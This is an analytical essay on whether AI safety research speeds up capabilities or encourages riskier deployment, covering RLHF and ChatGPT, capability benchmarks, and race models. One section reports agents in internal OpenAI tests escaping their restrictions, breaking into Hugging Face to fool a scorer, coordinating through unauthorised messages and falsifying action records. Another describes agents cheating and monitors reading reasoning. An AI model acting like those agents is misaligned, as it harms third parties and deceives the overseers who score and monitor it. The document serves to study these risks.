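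More capable models can speed up safety research and still leave it less advanced when dangerous AI arrives, if they speed up capabilities research more. Suppose dangerous AI is five years away at today's pace, and AI then makes capabilities research ten times as fast and safety research three times as fast. Dangerous AI would arrive in six months, and by then safety researchers would have done eighteen months' worth of work at today's pace instead of five years' worth.

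Capabilities research may lose its advantage in feedback. Once AI can do tasks that take a person months, measuring whether a new model is better at them will take a long time, while safety researchers may still learn a lot from short experiments. Chen and colleagues, however, expect the harder alignment failures to appear only when agents work for days, which would make those failures slow to study. They worry that alignment will therefore improve more slowly than capability. Their own experiments relied on half-hour training runs, so it is too early to say who is right.

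A commenter on Byrnes's essay gave a different reason to start automated research early. If three companies have the best models and one of them cares mainly about safety, perhaps a third of automated research will go to safety. If more companies catch up over the next two years, the share might fall to an eighth. This is a coherent case for speed, but companies could also raise the share directly by choosing to use their models for more safety research.

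### What the Hugging Face break-in taught

Failures in real systems can reveal problems that researchers would not have thought to test for. In July 2026, OpenAI ran internal tests of how well its models could find and exploit security weaknesses. OpenAI intended the agents to work alone and without internet access. The agents got around both restrictions and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

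OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Many had received a task that was impossible, usually by accident, and were looking for a way to pass anyway. They attacked Hugging Face mostly to look for clues about how the automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. They already had a way to produce the answers, but wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had got them.

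Some lessons concern behaviour that weaker models could hardly have shown. Agents divided up the work, and some risked failing their own tasks to gain information for the group. Others noted in their reasoning that the attack was unauthorised but joined in after a message from another agent, while a few refused. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the unauthorised communication to training in which agents were allowed to cooperate, and says the company is now building training tasks that teach models to distrust instructions from unauthorised sources. Someone studying one chatbot at a time would probably not have discovered this problem, so the incident supports Sotala's view that some safety problems become visible only in capable systems.

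Other lessons didn't require a stronger model. AI researchers have known for at least a decade that systems cheat on badly designed tasks. OpenAI had monitors that read models' written reasoning, but had not switched them on for these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The tests also lacked the instructions and software that surround its models in ChatGPT, which can make such attacks on infrastructure more than a hundred times less likely. OpenAI could also have learned from earlier signs, with much less harm. An internal team noticed in late May that agents were using a message board and reaching the internet, but the people who handled a related security problem in July didn't know how significant this was.

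Hugging Face suffered some of the harm, although it had no say in the tests. Agents ran their own code on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data and credentials. OpenAI quarantined the main model involved, delayed training runs and moved staff to security and safety work. It reports significant costs and delays to its frontier research. Anyone who counts the incident as a benefit of capabilities progress should weigh that benefit against these harms and delays, and remember that a failure by a more capable system might be impossible to recover from.

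It is also unclear how well the lessons will generalise. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents. OpenAI found that complex cheating and unauthorised communication both became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model. This is evidence against the hope that models behave better as they improve, and it fits Barak's view that alignment is not keeping up with the stakes. Rewarding models for stopping when a task is impossible may fix the problem, or it may be the kind of patch Byrnes warned about, which removes the visible symptom but leaves the tendency to cheat.

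Investigators can learn from a failure only if they can reconstruct it. Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI and examined mainly one week of activity. They had to let the company remove confidential information, but they say they noted any other removal that was important to their conclusions. They found that agents had falsified some of the recorded actions in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. The falsifications were small tests aimed at the automated scorer. The investigators found much of their evidence in the agents' reasoning, which the agents showed no sign of trying to disguise.

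Chen and colleagues relied on the same kind of evidence. Their monitor flagged cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a better score by chance. Anthropic thinks the monitor caught most of the cheating because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal misbehaviour in its reasoning, but warns that this may not be true of future models. If models stop revealing it, researchers will learn less from each failure while the failures become more dangerous.

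## How safety research can speed up capabilities

Safety research can also help capabilities research, often through the market. Customers dislike a model that invents facts or ignores instructions, so a technique that fixes these faults makes the model easier to sell. The revenue and publicity attract investment, which pays for the chips and researchers needed to build stronger models. This can happen even if the technique leaves every capability benchmark unchanged and so would have no capabilities externality under Hendrycks and Mazeika's rule.

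People argue most about RLHF, which researchers developed partly for safety reasons and OpenAI later used to train ChatGPT.

### From backflips to ChatGPT

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted to train AI systems on goals that nobody can write down as a formula, such as scrambling an egg. A crude formula may reward behaviour that nobody wanted, and they linked this problem to the wider worry about misalignment. They had people watch pairs of clips of an agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and pick the better one. A second neural network, the reward model, learned to predict these choices, and the agent trained to score highly with it. If the reward model gives two clips total scores of r₁ and r₂, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is

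e^(r₁) / [e^(r₁) + e^(r₂)].

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" describes training a reward model to predict which of two clips of an agent's behaviour a person would prefer. If one clip scores a point higher than the other, the predicted chance that a person will prefer it is 73%, and a two-point lead raises that to 88%. Because the reward model replaced human judgement most of the time, people had to judge less than 1% of the agent's interactions. About an hour of human feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

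Researchers then tried the method on language models. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), people preferred the resulting summaries to those of models trained only to imitate human examples, but not to a copy of the article's first three sentences. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reported summaries that beat those of much larger models trained by imitation. So by 2020 there was public evidence that human feedback could substitute for model size.

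The clearest evidence came from InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The researchers started from OpenAI's GPT-3 and hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers for the model to imitate, a step called supervised fine-tuning. The contractors then ranked the model's own answers. The researchers trained a reward model on these rankings and used it to train the final model. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, people preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time, or 71% if GPT-3 got a carefully written prompt.

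RLHF also took little compute. The run for the largest InstructGPT model used 60 petaflop/s-days, less than 2% of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, at least for their customers' tasks, money spent on aligning existing models did more good than money spent on training larger ones. A short note from the time, *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, recommended the work even to people who cared only about capabilities.

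RLHF lowered scores on some tests of reading comprehension and translation, though mixing in some of GPT-3's original training data recovered most of the loss. Ouyang and colleagues wanted the loss to be small because developers might otherwise choose more capable, unaligned models. This is awkward for safety researchers because companies most readily adopt a safety technique that is cheap and makes the product better, and such a technique is also the most likely to speed up capabilities.

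OpenAI released ChatGPT as a free research preview in November 2022. It trained the model with the same method as InstructGPT, but added conversations in which human trainers played both the user and the assistant (OpenAI, 2022). Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January 2023.

### What ChatGPT was worth

Paul Christiano, the 2017 paper's first author, defended RLHF research in 2023. He had wanted to get the basic technique working so that researchers could study how it fails and build more ambitious methods on it. Several proposals for supervising AI systems that are smarter than people use the same components. He also thought its commercial effect was small. He guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models between 2017 and 2020 had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent and perhaps brought powerful AI closer by a few days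 (0.3% of four years is about four days).

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, was baffled by this. He thought ChatGPT alone was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in capabilities research, because it had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation. He credited most of its success to RLHF, which he considered the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3.

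Christiano answered that other differences mattered more. ChatGPT was open to anyone and had a chat interface for ordinary users, while earlier models had mainly served developers. The underlying model had also improved since GPT-3. Most people had no idea how good language models had become, and he expected them to find out soon anyway, at the latest when GPT-4 came out. He complained that if every product, decision and discovery got as much credit as Habryka gave ChatGPT, the credit would add up to far more than all the variation in AI investment.

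Habryka and Christiano came closer to agreeing once Habryka explained his figures. He put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 to $500 billion, including what large technology companies spend internally, so $10 billion was an increase of 2 to 5%. Christiano was happy to accept that.

| | Christiano | Habryka |
|---|---|---|
| Main reason for ChatGPT's success | Interface, free release and public surprise | RLHF |
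| Could imitation of good dialogues have replaced RLHF? | Yes, with very similar effect | Not adequately |
| How much sooner AGI arrives because of ChatGPT | 1 to 4 weeks | 8 to 16 weeks |

Habryka's estimate is higher mainly because he thought this money would go more directly towards AGI than most AI spending, and guessed that this made it three to five times as harmful. He also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse. Neither of them measured any of this. One commenter thought the $200 to $500 billion figure was far too high and put the major companies' spending nearer $50 billion. If so, an extra $10 billion would be a 20% increase, so either the effect is much more important or the $10 billion figure is much less plausible.

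If RLHF accounts for half of ChatGPT's effect, Habryka's estimate implies that RLHF brought AGI four to eight weeks closer. That is much more than Christiano's figure of a few days, although his figure covers only his own part in the work.

### Would it have happened anyway?

The main disagreement is about how much the success depended on safety researchers' work on RLHF. They deserve little blame for speeding up capabilities if developers had a substitute that worked nearly as well, or if someone else would soon have developed RLHF.

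The InstructGPT experiment is more informative about substitutes for RLHF than either side's intuitions. About 73% of the time, people preferred the largest RLHF model to a model of the same size that had been trained only to imitate human answers. That is a clear advantage, but a preference rate doesn't measure how much better the answers were, since a model that was only slightly better every time would win 100% of comparisons.

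OpenAI's commercial models offer another comparison. According to a Scale.com post quoted in VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly*, OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 with supervised fine-tuning on human-written examples and highly rated model outputs, and text-davinci-003 with RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons in which the difference was real but modest. However, one commenter suggested that RLHF might matter more for avoiding terrible answers than for producing good ones, and a large company cares a great deal about avoiding terrible answers when deciding whether to release a chatbot.

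Habryka found support for this in Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which was hostile to some of its early users. Relying on a guess by the writer Gwern that Microsoft had trained Sydney without RLHF, he argued that the next best technique had produced a chatbot that was not economically viable. Another commenter thought that Microsoft had simply trained it badly, since Sydney repeated itself in ways that other models without RLHF did not. Sydney could also search the web, which gave users more ways to manipulate it. Sydney is therefore weak evidence, though it suggests that RLHF was harder to replace than Christiano implied.

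Christiano thought John Schulman, a reinforcement learning specialist whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, would have developed RLHF or something equally good anyway. Habryka was unconvinced because Schulman worked at the same company and was partly motivated by safety. He noted that Anthropic, where many of the same people worked, was the only other capabilities-focused lab to have built its own RLHF system before ChatGPT. Christiano replied that RLHF had not yet mattered much commercially, and that others would have adopted it once it did.

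This seems likely, given how cheap the method was and how much OpenAI had published about it. But the argument also reduces the credit that RLHF research deserves. If others would have developed RLHF two years later, the early work gave the world only two extra years of its safety benefits. Habryka also remembered earlier defenders of RLHF making a different case to him, that the work probably wouldn't happen without them and wouldn't remove an obstacle to selling AI.

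Christiano answered that an early start lets researchers move on to harder problems sooner. But he admitted that most of the follow-up work had not gone well on models as weak as GPT-3. He had expected methods such as debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge, to become interesting with models about a hundred times smaller than they turned out to need. His concession means researchers could have waited for stronger models, which weakens the case for early RLHF work more than anything Habryka wrote about investment.

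### An estimate for the whole field

Christiano also estimated that if 10% of AI researchers worked on safety and none of them worried about side effects on capabilities, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1%. He reasoned that even 10% more capabilities researchers would speed it up by only about 3%, because they would get in each other's way and progress also depends on computing power. Safety researchers should add less, since they aren't trying to speed anything up.

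These assumptions are easy to test. If the speed of progress is proportional to a power of the number of researchers, 3% more speed from 10% more people implies an exponent of about 0.31. Let e be the average safety researcher's contribution to capabilities, as a fraction of a capabilities researcher's. With 10 safety researchers for every 90 capabilities researchers, progress is

(1 + e/9)^0.31

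times as fast as it would be without the safety researchers' side effects.

| Average contribution (e) | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.3% |
| 29% | 1.0% |
| 60% | 2.0% |
| 100% | 3.3% |

The estimate therefore holds if the average safety researcher contributes less than about 29% as much to capabilities as a capabilities researcher does. Most plausibly do, but a few unusual projects could raise the average a lot. Suppose 99 out of 100 safety researchers each contribute 10% as much as a capabilities researcher, and the other invents something like RLHF and contributes as much as 50 capabilities researchers. The average is then 60%, and the speed-up is 2%. One commenter thought this was roughly the situation, because safety researchers come up with an unusually large share of the field's original ideas. Christiano replied that original ideas had mattered far less than willingness to spend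 money on larger models.

Even a 2% speed-up would bring the endpoint forward by only about ten weeks over ten years, and a 1% speed-up by about five. In Gan's scenario, which lasts 18 months, a 1% speed-up would add roughly 0.015 to the cumulative hazard, while safety research removes 8.3% of all later hazard every month.

The estimate leaves out people who worry about AI risk but have worked on capabilities deliberately. Christiano considered their work a much more plausible source of acceleration than the side effects of safety research. His main example was OpenAI's training of GPT-3, which showed other companies what larger models could do. A lab founded for safety reasons could speed up progress a great deal in this way even if its safety research had no side effects.

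An essay from Conjecture, an AI safety company, argued against this way of thinking. It said that people often miss good ideas for years, so researchers shouldn't assume that someone else is about to find theirs. It also warned that many small accelerations add up, and that money and prestige push researchers to find excuses for capabilities work. The warning about motives is a good reason to ask for evidence, but the one about small accelerations has less force against Christiano's 1%, which already covers all safety researchers combined.

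The essay's main argument was that progress is exponential, so a small early gain has large effects later. Commenters pointed out that this doesn't follow. If capability doubles every year, a discovery that raises it by 10% brings any later milestone forward by about seven weeks, whether the discovery comes now or in a decade. Early gains matter more if growth is faster than exponential. For example, if AI increasingly speeds up its own development, the time left until dangerous AI might be inversely proportional to current capability. A 10% gain would then remove an eleventh of the remaining time, which is about eleven months if ten years remain but only about one month if one year remains. Anyone who expects AI to automate AI research therefore has a better reason to take the essay's conclusion seriously than the one the essay gives.

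### Measuring capabilities

Tests of what AI systems can do raise the same problem. They don't make a model safer or more capable, but the public and officials can learn about dangerous abilities from the results, and companies and investors can use the same results to decide where to put their money.

Christiano (2023) defended such tests in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, at the request of ARC Evals, a group he had helped set up and that later became METR. He made what he called a wild guess that the benefits of sharing this information were five to ten times the harm from the resulting acceleration. His main worry was that developers who underestimate a model will take too few precautions, for example because they think it can't tell a test from real use or get around their controls. OpenAI's agents later got around such controls when they broke into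 Hugging Face.

He also thought that acceleration costs less than people fear, because some of the time comes back later as an overhang shrinks. For work on language-model agents, he guessed that speeding up progress by one day now slows it by half a day later. If a day close to dangerous AI is worth twice as much as a day now, the net effect is

−1 + 0.5 × 2 = 0.

But Christiano considered anything from 0 to 0.9 days reasonable. If only 0.2 days are recovered, a later day has to be worth five times as much as an earlier one to make up for the day lost.

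METR's best-known result is a graph of the length of tasks that AI agents can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. In 2026, someone who had written one of METR's test tasks argued that the graph had probably increased existential risk. The strongest evidence is from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, whose *2026* cites METR's measurements and calls the performance of such agents the "one exponential curve to bet on". The critic also compared the graph to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Gordon Moore described the law as a self-fulfilling prophecy, because chip companies invested enough to keep up with it.

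A commenter in *Is benchmarking AI capabilities positive EV*, an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, said that benchmarks also give companies a target to compete over and better tools for measuring their own progress. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, doubts that the benefits will ever arrive. In an exchange quoted in *I do admit, it's not obvious developing this is helping?*, she argued that no scientific result will replace advocacy, because most people know too little about AI to interpret the findings without help. Jim Babcock replied that experts also need the results to understand what is happening.

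The best defence is that AI companies already know most of this. As a commenter observed in *Could someone who thinks capabilities benchmarks are safety work explain the basic idea to me?*, companies have their own tests, so public ones mostly inform everyone else. A METR employee made a similar point about self-improving AI, which companies were pursuing before most of the public thought it possible. The employee also suggested that if the main effect of METR's graph were to speed up AI, companies would ask METR how to make their models better agents, and customers would choose models by their scores on the graph.

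Sequoia's article shows that an investor found METR's graph persuasive, but not that anyone invested more because of it, and investors could also look at sales. The trend began years before METR published the graph in March 2025, so the graph cannot have caused the early part. It may have helped sustain the later part, but nobody has measured that. Without tests like METR's, however, companies would still know roughly what their models can do, while governments and outside researchers would have to take their word for it.

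### What to publish

The case for publishing a result depends partly on who learns from it. Measurements of how dangerous a model is mostly inform people outside the labs, while recipes for training better agents mostly help the labs. When ARC Evals described its tests of GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude in 2023, it published its findings but left out transcripts and the details of how its agents worked. Christiano thought this was too cautious. METR has since kept many of its tasks private and chosen not to publish a leaderboard, which should make its results a little less useful as a target.

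Secrecy is harder to justify for safety techniques, because a technique protects people only if the companies building dangerous systems use it. If OpenAI had kept RLHF secret, it would have denied its rivals some commercial value, but also made it harder for them to align their models. Secrecy makes more sense for the theoretical work Soares had in mind, where a discovery might lead to much stronger AI but wouldn't immediately help make current models safer.

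Avoiding whole areas of research also sets safety work back. One commenter on the Conjecture essay guessed that side effects cancel about 1% of the value of safety work, and that giving up 30% of possible topics would do far more damage than cutting all safety work by 30%. The 1% figure is as speculative as Habryka's $10 billion, but the second claim is sensible, because researchers who crowd into the remaining topics will repeat each other's work.

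Companies can also publish research without hyping it. Christiano thought critics should object to labs that deliberately generate hype, not to safety research that happens to improve their products. He pointed out that Anthropic had trained a chatbot very similar to ChatGPT well before ChatGPT's release and used it for research without attracting much attention, even though a public demonstration would have helped it raise money.

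## How safety progress can lead to riskier deployment

A safety technique can do harm even if it adds nothing to capabilities, because it may lead a company to deploy a system it would otherwise have held back. Economists use the term risk compensation for cases where people take more risk because they are better protected. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that drivers had responded to safer cars by driving more dangerously, and that this cancelled most of the benefit. Many later studies of ordinary drivers found little or no such effect. The evidence is stronger for NASCAR races, where driving slightly faster can decide who wins, and AI companies are arguably more like racing drivers than ordinary ones.

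An example with invented numbers shows what the harm depends on. Suppose a company's leaders deploy a model only if they think the chance of catastrophe is at most 10%. They know of problems that carry a 15% risk, and there are other problems, carrying a 10% risk, that they don't know about. They wait. Researchers then cut the visible risk to 2%, and the leaders deploy. If the two risks are independent, the true risk is

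1 − 0.98 × 0.90 = 11.8%,

which is above the leaders' own limit. But if they would have deployed anyway, the same research halves the risk, from 23.5% to 11.8%.

If the leaders would otherwise have either deployed right away or never deployed, the research helps only if the chance that they would have deployed was above about 50%. A more realistic alternative to deploying right away is that they would have waited a few years and then deployed with a visible risk of 2% and a hidden risk of, say, 7%, because researchers would have used the time to work on the hidden problems too. The true risk after waiting would then have been 8.9%, and the research helps if the chance that the leaders would have deployed without waiting was above about 20%.

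### Problems that leaders can see

The computer engineer Wei Dai made this argument in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, a post from November 2025. Company leaders and officials can recognise a legible problem, so they hesitate to deploy AI until it is solved. An illegible problem is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot, so they may deploy without solving it. Dai argued that work on highly legible problems has low or even negative value, because it brings deployment forward and leaves less time to solve the illegible ones. Work on an illegible problem can also become harmful if someone makes that problem legible while others remain illegible.

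He concluded that the most important work is making hidden problems visible, which he considered almost as good as solving them. In the example, leaders who knew about the hidden 10% would see a total risk of 11.8% instead of 2% after the research, and would keep waiting. Dai was less hopeful about working on hidden problems directly, because a company is unlikely to adopt the solution to a problem it doesn't recognise.

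Dai had the idea while trying to work out why he felt bad about Carlsmith joining Anthropic to work on alignment, even though he had long wanted more philosophers in the field. A commenter replied that one way to make a hidden problem visible is to think about it and then explain it to Anthropic's staff. Dai agreed, and hoped Carlsmith would do more of this. A commenter on his follow-up post, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, made a similar exception for people at AI companies who are trying to make hidden problems visible to their colleagues.

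Several commenters doubted that leaders stop when they can see a problem. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, had called itself "MechaHitler". Another expected competition to push companies to deploy even when they could plainly see a 20% risk of catastrophe. However, OpenAI did delay training runs, though only after its agents had broken into another company, Hugging Face. In the more realistic version of Dai's example, the research does more harm than good only if leaders wait more than 80% of the time.

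Another commenter was suspicious of the argument's form, which is that nobody should do a good thing because people will respond badly to it. Dai answered that the case against capabilities research has the same form, because a more capable AI also does no harm unless someone deploys it too early or fails to secure it. The commenter thought capabilities research was different because it directly involves building something dangerous. The Hugging Face break-in supports the commenter to some extent, since it happened during internal tests, before anyone had decided to deploy anything. Still, Dai is right that the difference is one of degree. Anyone who condemns capabilities research for what other people will do with it should also consider what they will do with safety research.

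The same commenter worried less about false confidence than about fixes that make hidden problems worse, and gave RLHF as the main example. Others defended work on visible problems, arguing that trying to solve a partly visible problem may be the best way to get people to take it seriously. Dai brought up Christiano's defence of RLHF as groundwork for harder problems, and replied that there might be even less visible problems that would be safer and more valuable to work on.

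One commenter complained that the post gave no examples of illegible problems. He suspected that researchers had neglected many such problems for good reason, and that Dai's advice might move scarce talent away from urgent work. Dai pointed him to a list of open problems in philosophy, but the commenter thought most of them could wait until after AGI, provided that people could still correct the AGI. His objection matters because "illegible" is a flattering word for any problem that other people find unconvincing, and outsiders can't easily tell whether such a problem is a neglected danger or a bad idea.

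### When a partial solution is worse than none

Nathan Barnard had earlier asked under what conditions safety research makes an unsafe deployment more likely. He saw two main reasons a company might hold back a very powerful system. Serious failures make it unprofitable, since nobody will buy a cleaning robot that occasionally kills babies, and the company's leaders don't want to die. Safety research weakens both reasons.

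In Barnard's worst case, alignment is very hard, decision-makers don't realise this, and safety is all or nothing. Existing methods then make weak systems reliable enough to sell, and decision-makers conclude from the lack of accidents that the next system will be safe too. A little more research barely raises the chance of a real solution. If failures instead become gradually less harmful as knowledge grows, any research reduces the damage. And if researchers could narrowly succeed or narrowly fail to solve alignment in time, extra research is extremely valuable.

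Barnard thought the choice of topic also matters. Companies have good reason to fix faults in their own products, so outsiders who fix them are often doing work that would have happened anyway. Theoretical research helps everyone and is hard to profit from, so outsiders add more by doing it. This means their work could do more harm as well as more good, because a theoretical advance that nobody else would have made could also be what makes a nearly safe AGI profitable.

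Barnard favoured continuing the research when in doubt, arguing that a research programme is much easier to stop than to start. A commenter plausibly replied that the opposite is often true, because people who are paid to do something are hard to stop, especially when outsiders can't judge the work.

### Why selfish actors launch too early

Risk compensation doesn't require anyone to misjudge the danger. Damon Binder showed this with a model of when to launch a superintelligent system. Let x be the chance that a launch destroys humanity's prospects, and b the yearly chance that something else does so first. Humanity's chance of success is the chance of lasting until the launch multiplied by 1 − x. Waiting raises it as long as

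yearly fall in x > b × (1 − x).

The factor 1 − x is there because surviving the other dangers helps only if the launch then succeeds. For small x, this is Carlsmith's test. If x falls at a continuous rate r, the best time to launch is when

x = b/(b + r).

Bostrom's launch rule has the same form but replaces b with a person's yearly chance of dying. If the background risk is 0.1% a year and the launch risk falls by a tenth each year, humanity should wait until the launch risk is about 1%.

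Most governments and companies care more about their own survival than humanity's, and a government can lose a war that humanity survives. So its b is higher than humanity's, and it will accept a riskier launch. Suppose a government puts its yearly chance of destruction at 1%, and the launch risk starts at 20%. The last column below combines the launch risk with humanity's background risk up to the launch.

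| | Risk at launch | Wait before launch | Total risk to humanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for humanity | 1.0% | 30 years | 3.9% |
| Best for the government | 9.1% | 7.9 years | 9.8% |
| Best for the government, after a new technique halves the launch risk | 9.1% | 1 year | 9.2% |

The technique halves the danger of the system but lowers the total risk to humanity by only 0.6 percentage points, because the government uses almost all of the improvement to launch seven years earlier.

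Binder warned that publishing a safety technique could raise existential risk if it makes a launch acceptable to a selfish actor while the launch is still too dangerous for humanity. In this calculation total risk falls slightly, because the government would eventually have launched at 9.1% anyway. Total risk would rise only if something better, such as a treaty or a change of government, would have happened during the seven lost years. That is quite possible, but the calculation doesn't assume it.

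### Spending safety on performance

Competition gives developers another reason to trade a safety improvement for higher performance. In *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, Trager, Bova and colleagues (2022) ask whether safety breakthroughs always lead to safer AI systems. In their model, each level of safety has a maximum level of performance, so a company can build a more capable system by accepting more risk. A breakthrough makes a system with a given level of performance safer. But it also reduces the danger of pursuing higher performance, and a company that forgoes the extra performance may lose to a competitor.

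A much simpler race than theirs shows how this can cancel the whole benefit. Each of two companies chooses a performance level and runs a disaster risk of a for each unit of performance. A company's chance of winning is its share of the total performance, and it gains only if it avoids a disaster. If it chooses p and its rival chooses q, its expected payoff is

[p/(p + q)] × (1 − a × p).

When each company makes its best reply to the other, both choose a performance level of p = 1/(3a), and each runs a risk of a × p, or 33%. If a safety breakthrough halves a, both companies double their performance, and the risk stays at 33%.

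Developers stop trading safety for performance when they can't raise performance any further. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, which explains the model by Trager and colleagues, calls this limit the performance boundary. Suppose that getting above 50 units is prohibitively expensive. With *a* at 1%, the two companies choose 33 units and a 33% risk. If *a* falls to 0.5%, they would like 67 units but stop at 50, so the risk falls to 25%. Any further fall in *a* then reduces the risk.

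Safety research can therefore do the most good when companies are careless. Companies that ignored safety would have been at 50 units from the start, with a 50% risk, and the same breakthrough would have halved that risk. More careful companies have room to increase performance, so a small safety improvement may achieve nothing. Modeling Cooperation says a breakthrough can even raise the total risk, but only if it helps at every level of performance and a particular formula decides who wins the race. It considers this combination highly unlikely in practice.

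One economic model of a single lab with no rivals produces a net rise in risk more easily. The chance of survival is e^(−C/S), where C is capability and S is safety knowledge. Survival is worth C + k to the lab, where k is the value of life without AI. The lab does best by choosing C = S − k, or no AI if S is below k. The table sets k to 1 and compares a lab that can always add capability with one whose capability can't exceed 3.

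| Safety knowledge (S) | Capability chosen, no limit | Chance of survival | Capability chosen, limit of 3 | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 3 | 47% |
| 8 | 7 | 42% | 3 | 69% |
| 30 | 29 | 38% | 3 | 90% |

At first, AI is so dangerous that the lab builds none. Better safety makes AI worth building, which makes survival less likely. Aviation probably went through something similar. If planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, hardly anyone would fly, and fewer people would die in crashes. Later safety improvements saved lives because an airline gains very little by flying recklessly. The lab's choice is rational, since it values what AI offers enough to accept the risk, but anyone who cares mainly about survival would rather the lab had stayed at S = 1.

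The exponential formula in this model assumes that a safety technique helps very capable systems as well as modest ones. A technique that only protects the systems companies were about to deploy gives them less reason to deploy stronger ones. A legal limit on capability would also preserve the safety benefit. A limit on risk may not, because companies can use each new technique to build a stronger system that only just passes, like the leaders with their 10% rule. A risk limit still helps if it is stricter than what companies would choose themselves. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models minimum safety standards and finds that suitable standards for both the makers of general AI and the firms that adapt it improve safety and performance, compared with regulating neither or only one.

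How much of this applies to AI depends on whether safety worries are holding developers back. A commenter on the single-lab model thought they mostly weren't, in which case safety work would simply reduce risk. The model's author agreed about the present but expected this to change once AI offered enormous benefits along with large risks. The commenter added that much safety research helps people agree on how dangerous AI is, which makes one unusually optimistic developer less likely to go ahead alone.

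The effect of safety progress also depends on what developers hold fixed. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes developers with only limited willingness to give up usefulness for safety. When safety techniques sacrifice less usefulness, a company that will always give up 5% of its product's usefulness gets more protection, while a company that always accepts a 10% risk gets a more capable product instead. Redwood notes that developers don't necessarily choose the measures that add the most safety for the usefulness lost, and there is little evidence about which kind of company is more common.

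*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a simulated race in which participants could develop a technology safely or take a faster, unsafe option. They responded to their opponent's most recent choice, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. This suggests that a company that is losing may be the most likely to use a safety improvement to move faster. But the participants weren't running companies, and the experiment doesn't show what they would have done if safe development had become easier.

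### The climb to Armageddon

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI safety*, develop a more sweeping argument, that safety measures are harmful because they let AI systems become more powerful before they fail. They compare AI to a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall, so giving it to her may turn a few broken bones into a death. The version of the argument that allows for uncertainty has four premises:

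1. A safety failure will certainly occur. They suggest counting an event as a failure if it directly kills at least 10,000 people.
2. The more powerful people expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse they should expect the world to be.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure.
4. People shouldn't do things that they expect to make the world worse.

The argument isn't an objection to safety measures in general. Sterilising surgical instruments, for example, doesn't make them more dangerous later, so the second and third premises don't apply.

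Cappelen and colleagues consider three responses, one of which comes from optimists, who reject the first premise in the hope that safety will improve faster than danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues reply that safety always depends on fallible people and devices, and that near-perfect safety takes ever more precision, while doing damage takes none. They argue that even if AI strengthens safety and danger equally, danger will get ahead at some point, and the later a lapse comes, the worse it will be.

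Mitigators accept that AI will fail but want to limit the damage, like someone who puts a net under the climber. Cappelen and colleagues answer that mitigation relies on the same fallible people, that some damage is irreversible, and that mitigation may delay failure until AI is more powerful. They concede that some measures both make failure less likely and limit the damage. Handles fixed to the rock would help prevent a fall and give the climber something to grab if she does fall, so they could be a good idea even though she climbs higher.

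Holists say that the first failure isn't all that matters. People may learn from it, or the benefits of AI may outweigh the harm. It may also be impossible to prevent the worst outcome, and then preventing smaller disasters on the way is still worthwhile. Cappelen and colleagues illustrate this with a terrorist who plans to attack a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. Someone who can save only the village makes the first successful attack fifteen times as deadly, but reduces the total deaths by 2,000. Cappelen and colleagues accept that saving the village is right, but reply that AI is different because nobody can be sure the worst will happen, since a superintelligence might ignore people.

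This reply shows that the argument is weakest where it assumes the worst outcome is certain. If it isn't certain, a safety measure may prevent it altogether, and that could easily be worth a more serious first accident. To calculate the effect of dropping that assumption, suppose AI gains one unit of power each year, a failure does one unit of damage per unit of power, and a safety measure cuts the yearly chance of a first failure from 20% to 10%.

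| How long the danger lasts | Chance of failure, without → with the measure | Expected damage, without → with the measure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 67% → 41% | 1.7 → 1.1 |
| 10 years | 89% → 65% | 3.4 → 3.0 |
| 20 years | 99% → 88% | 4.7 → 6.4 |
| Forever | 100% → 100% | 5 → 10 |

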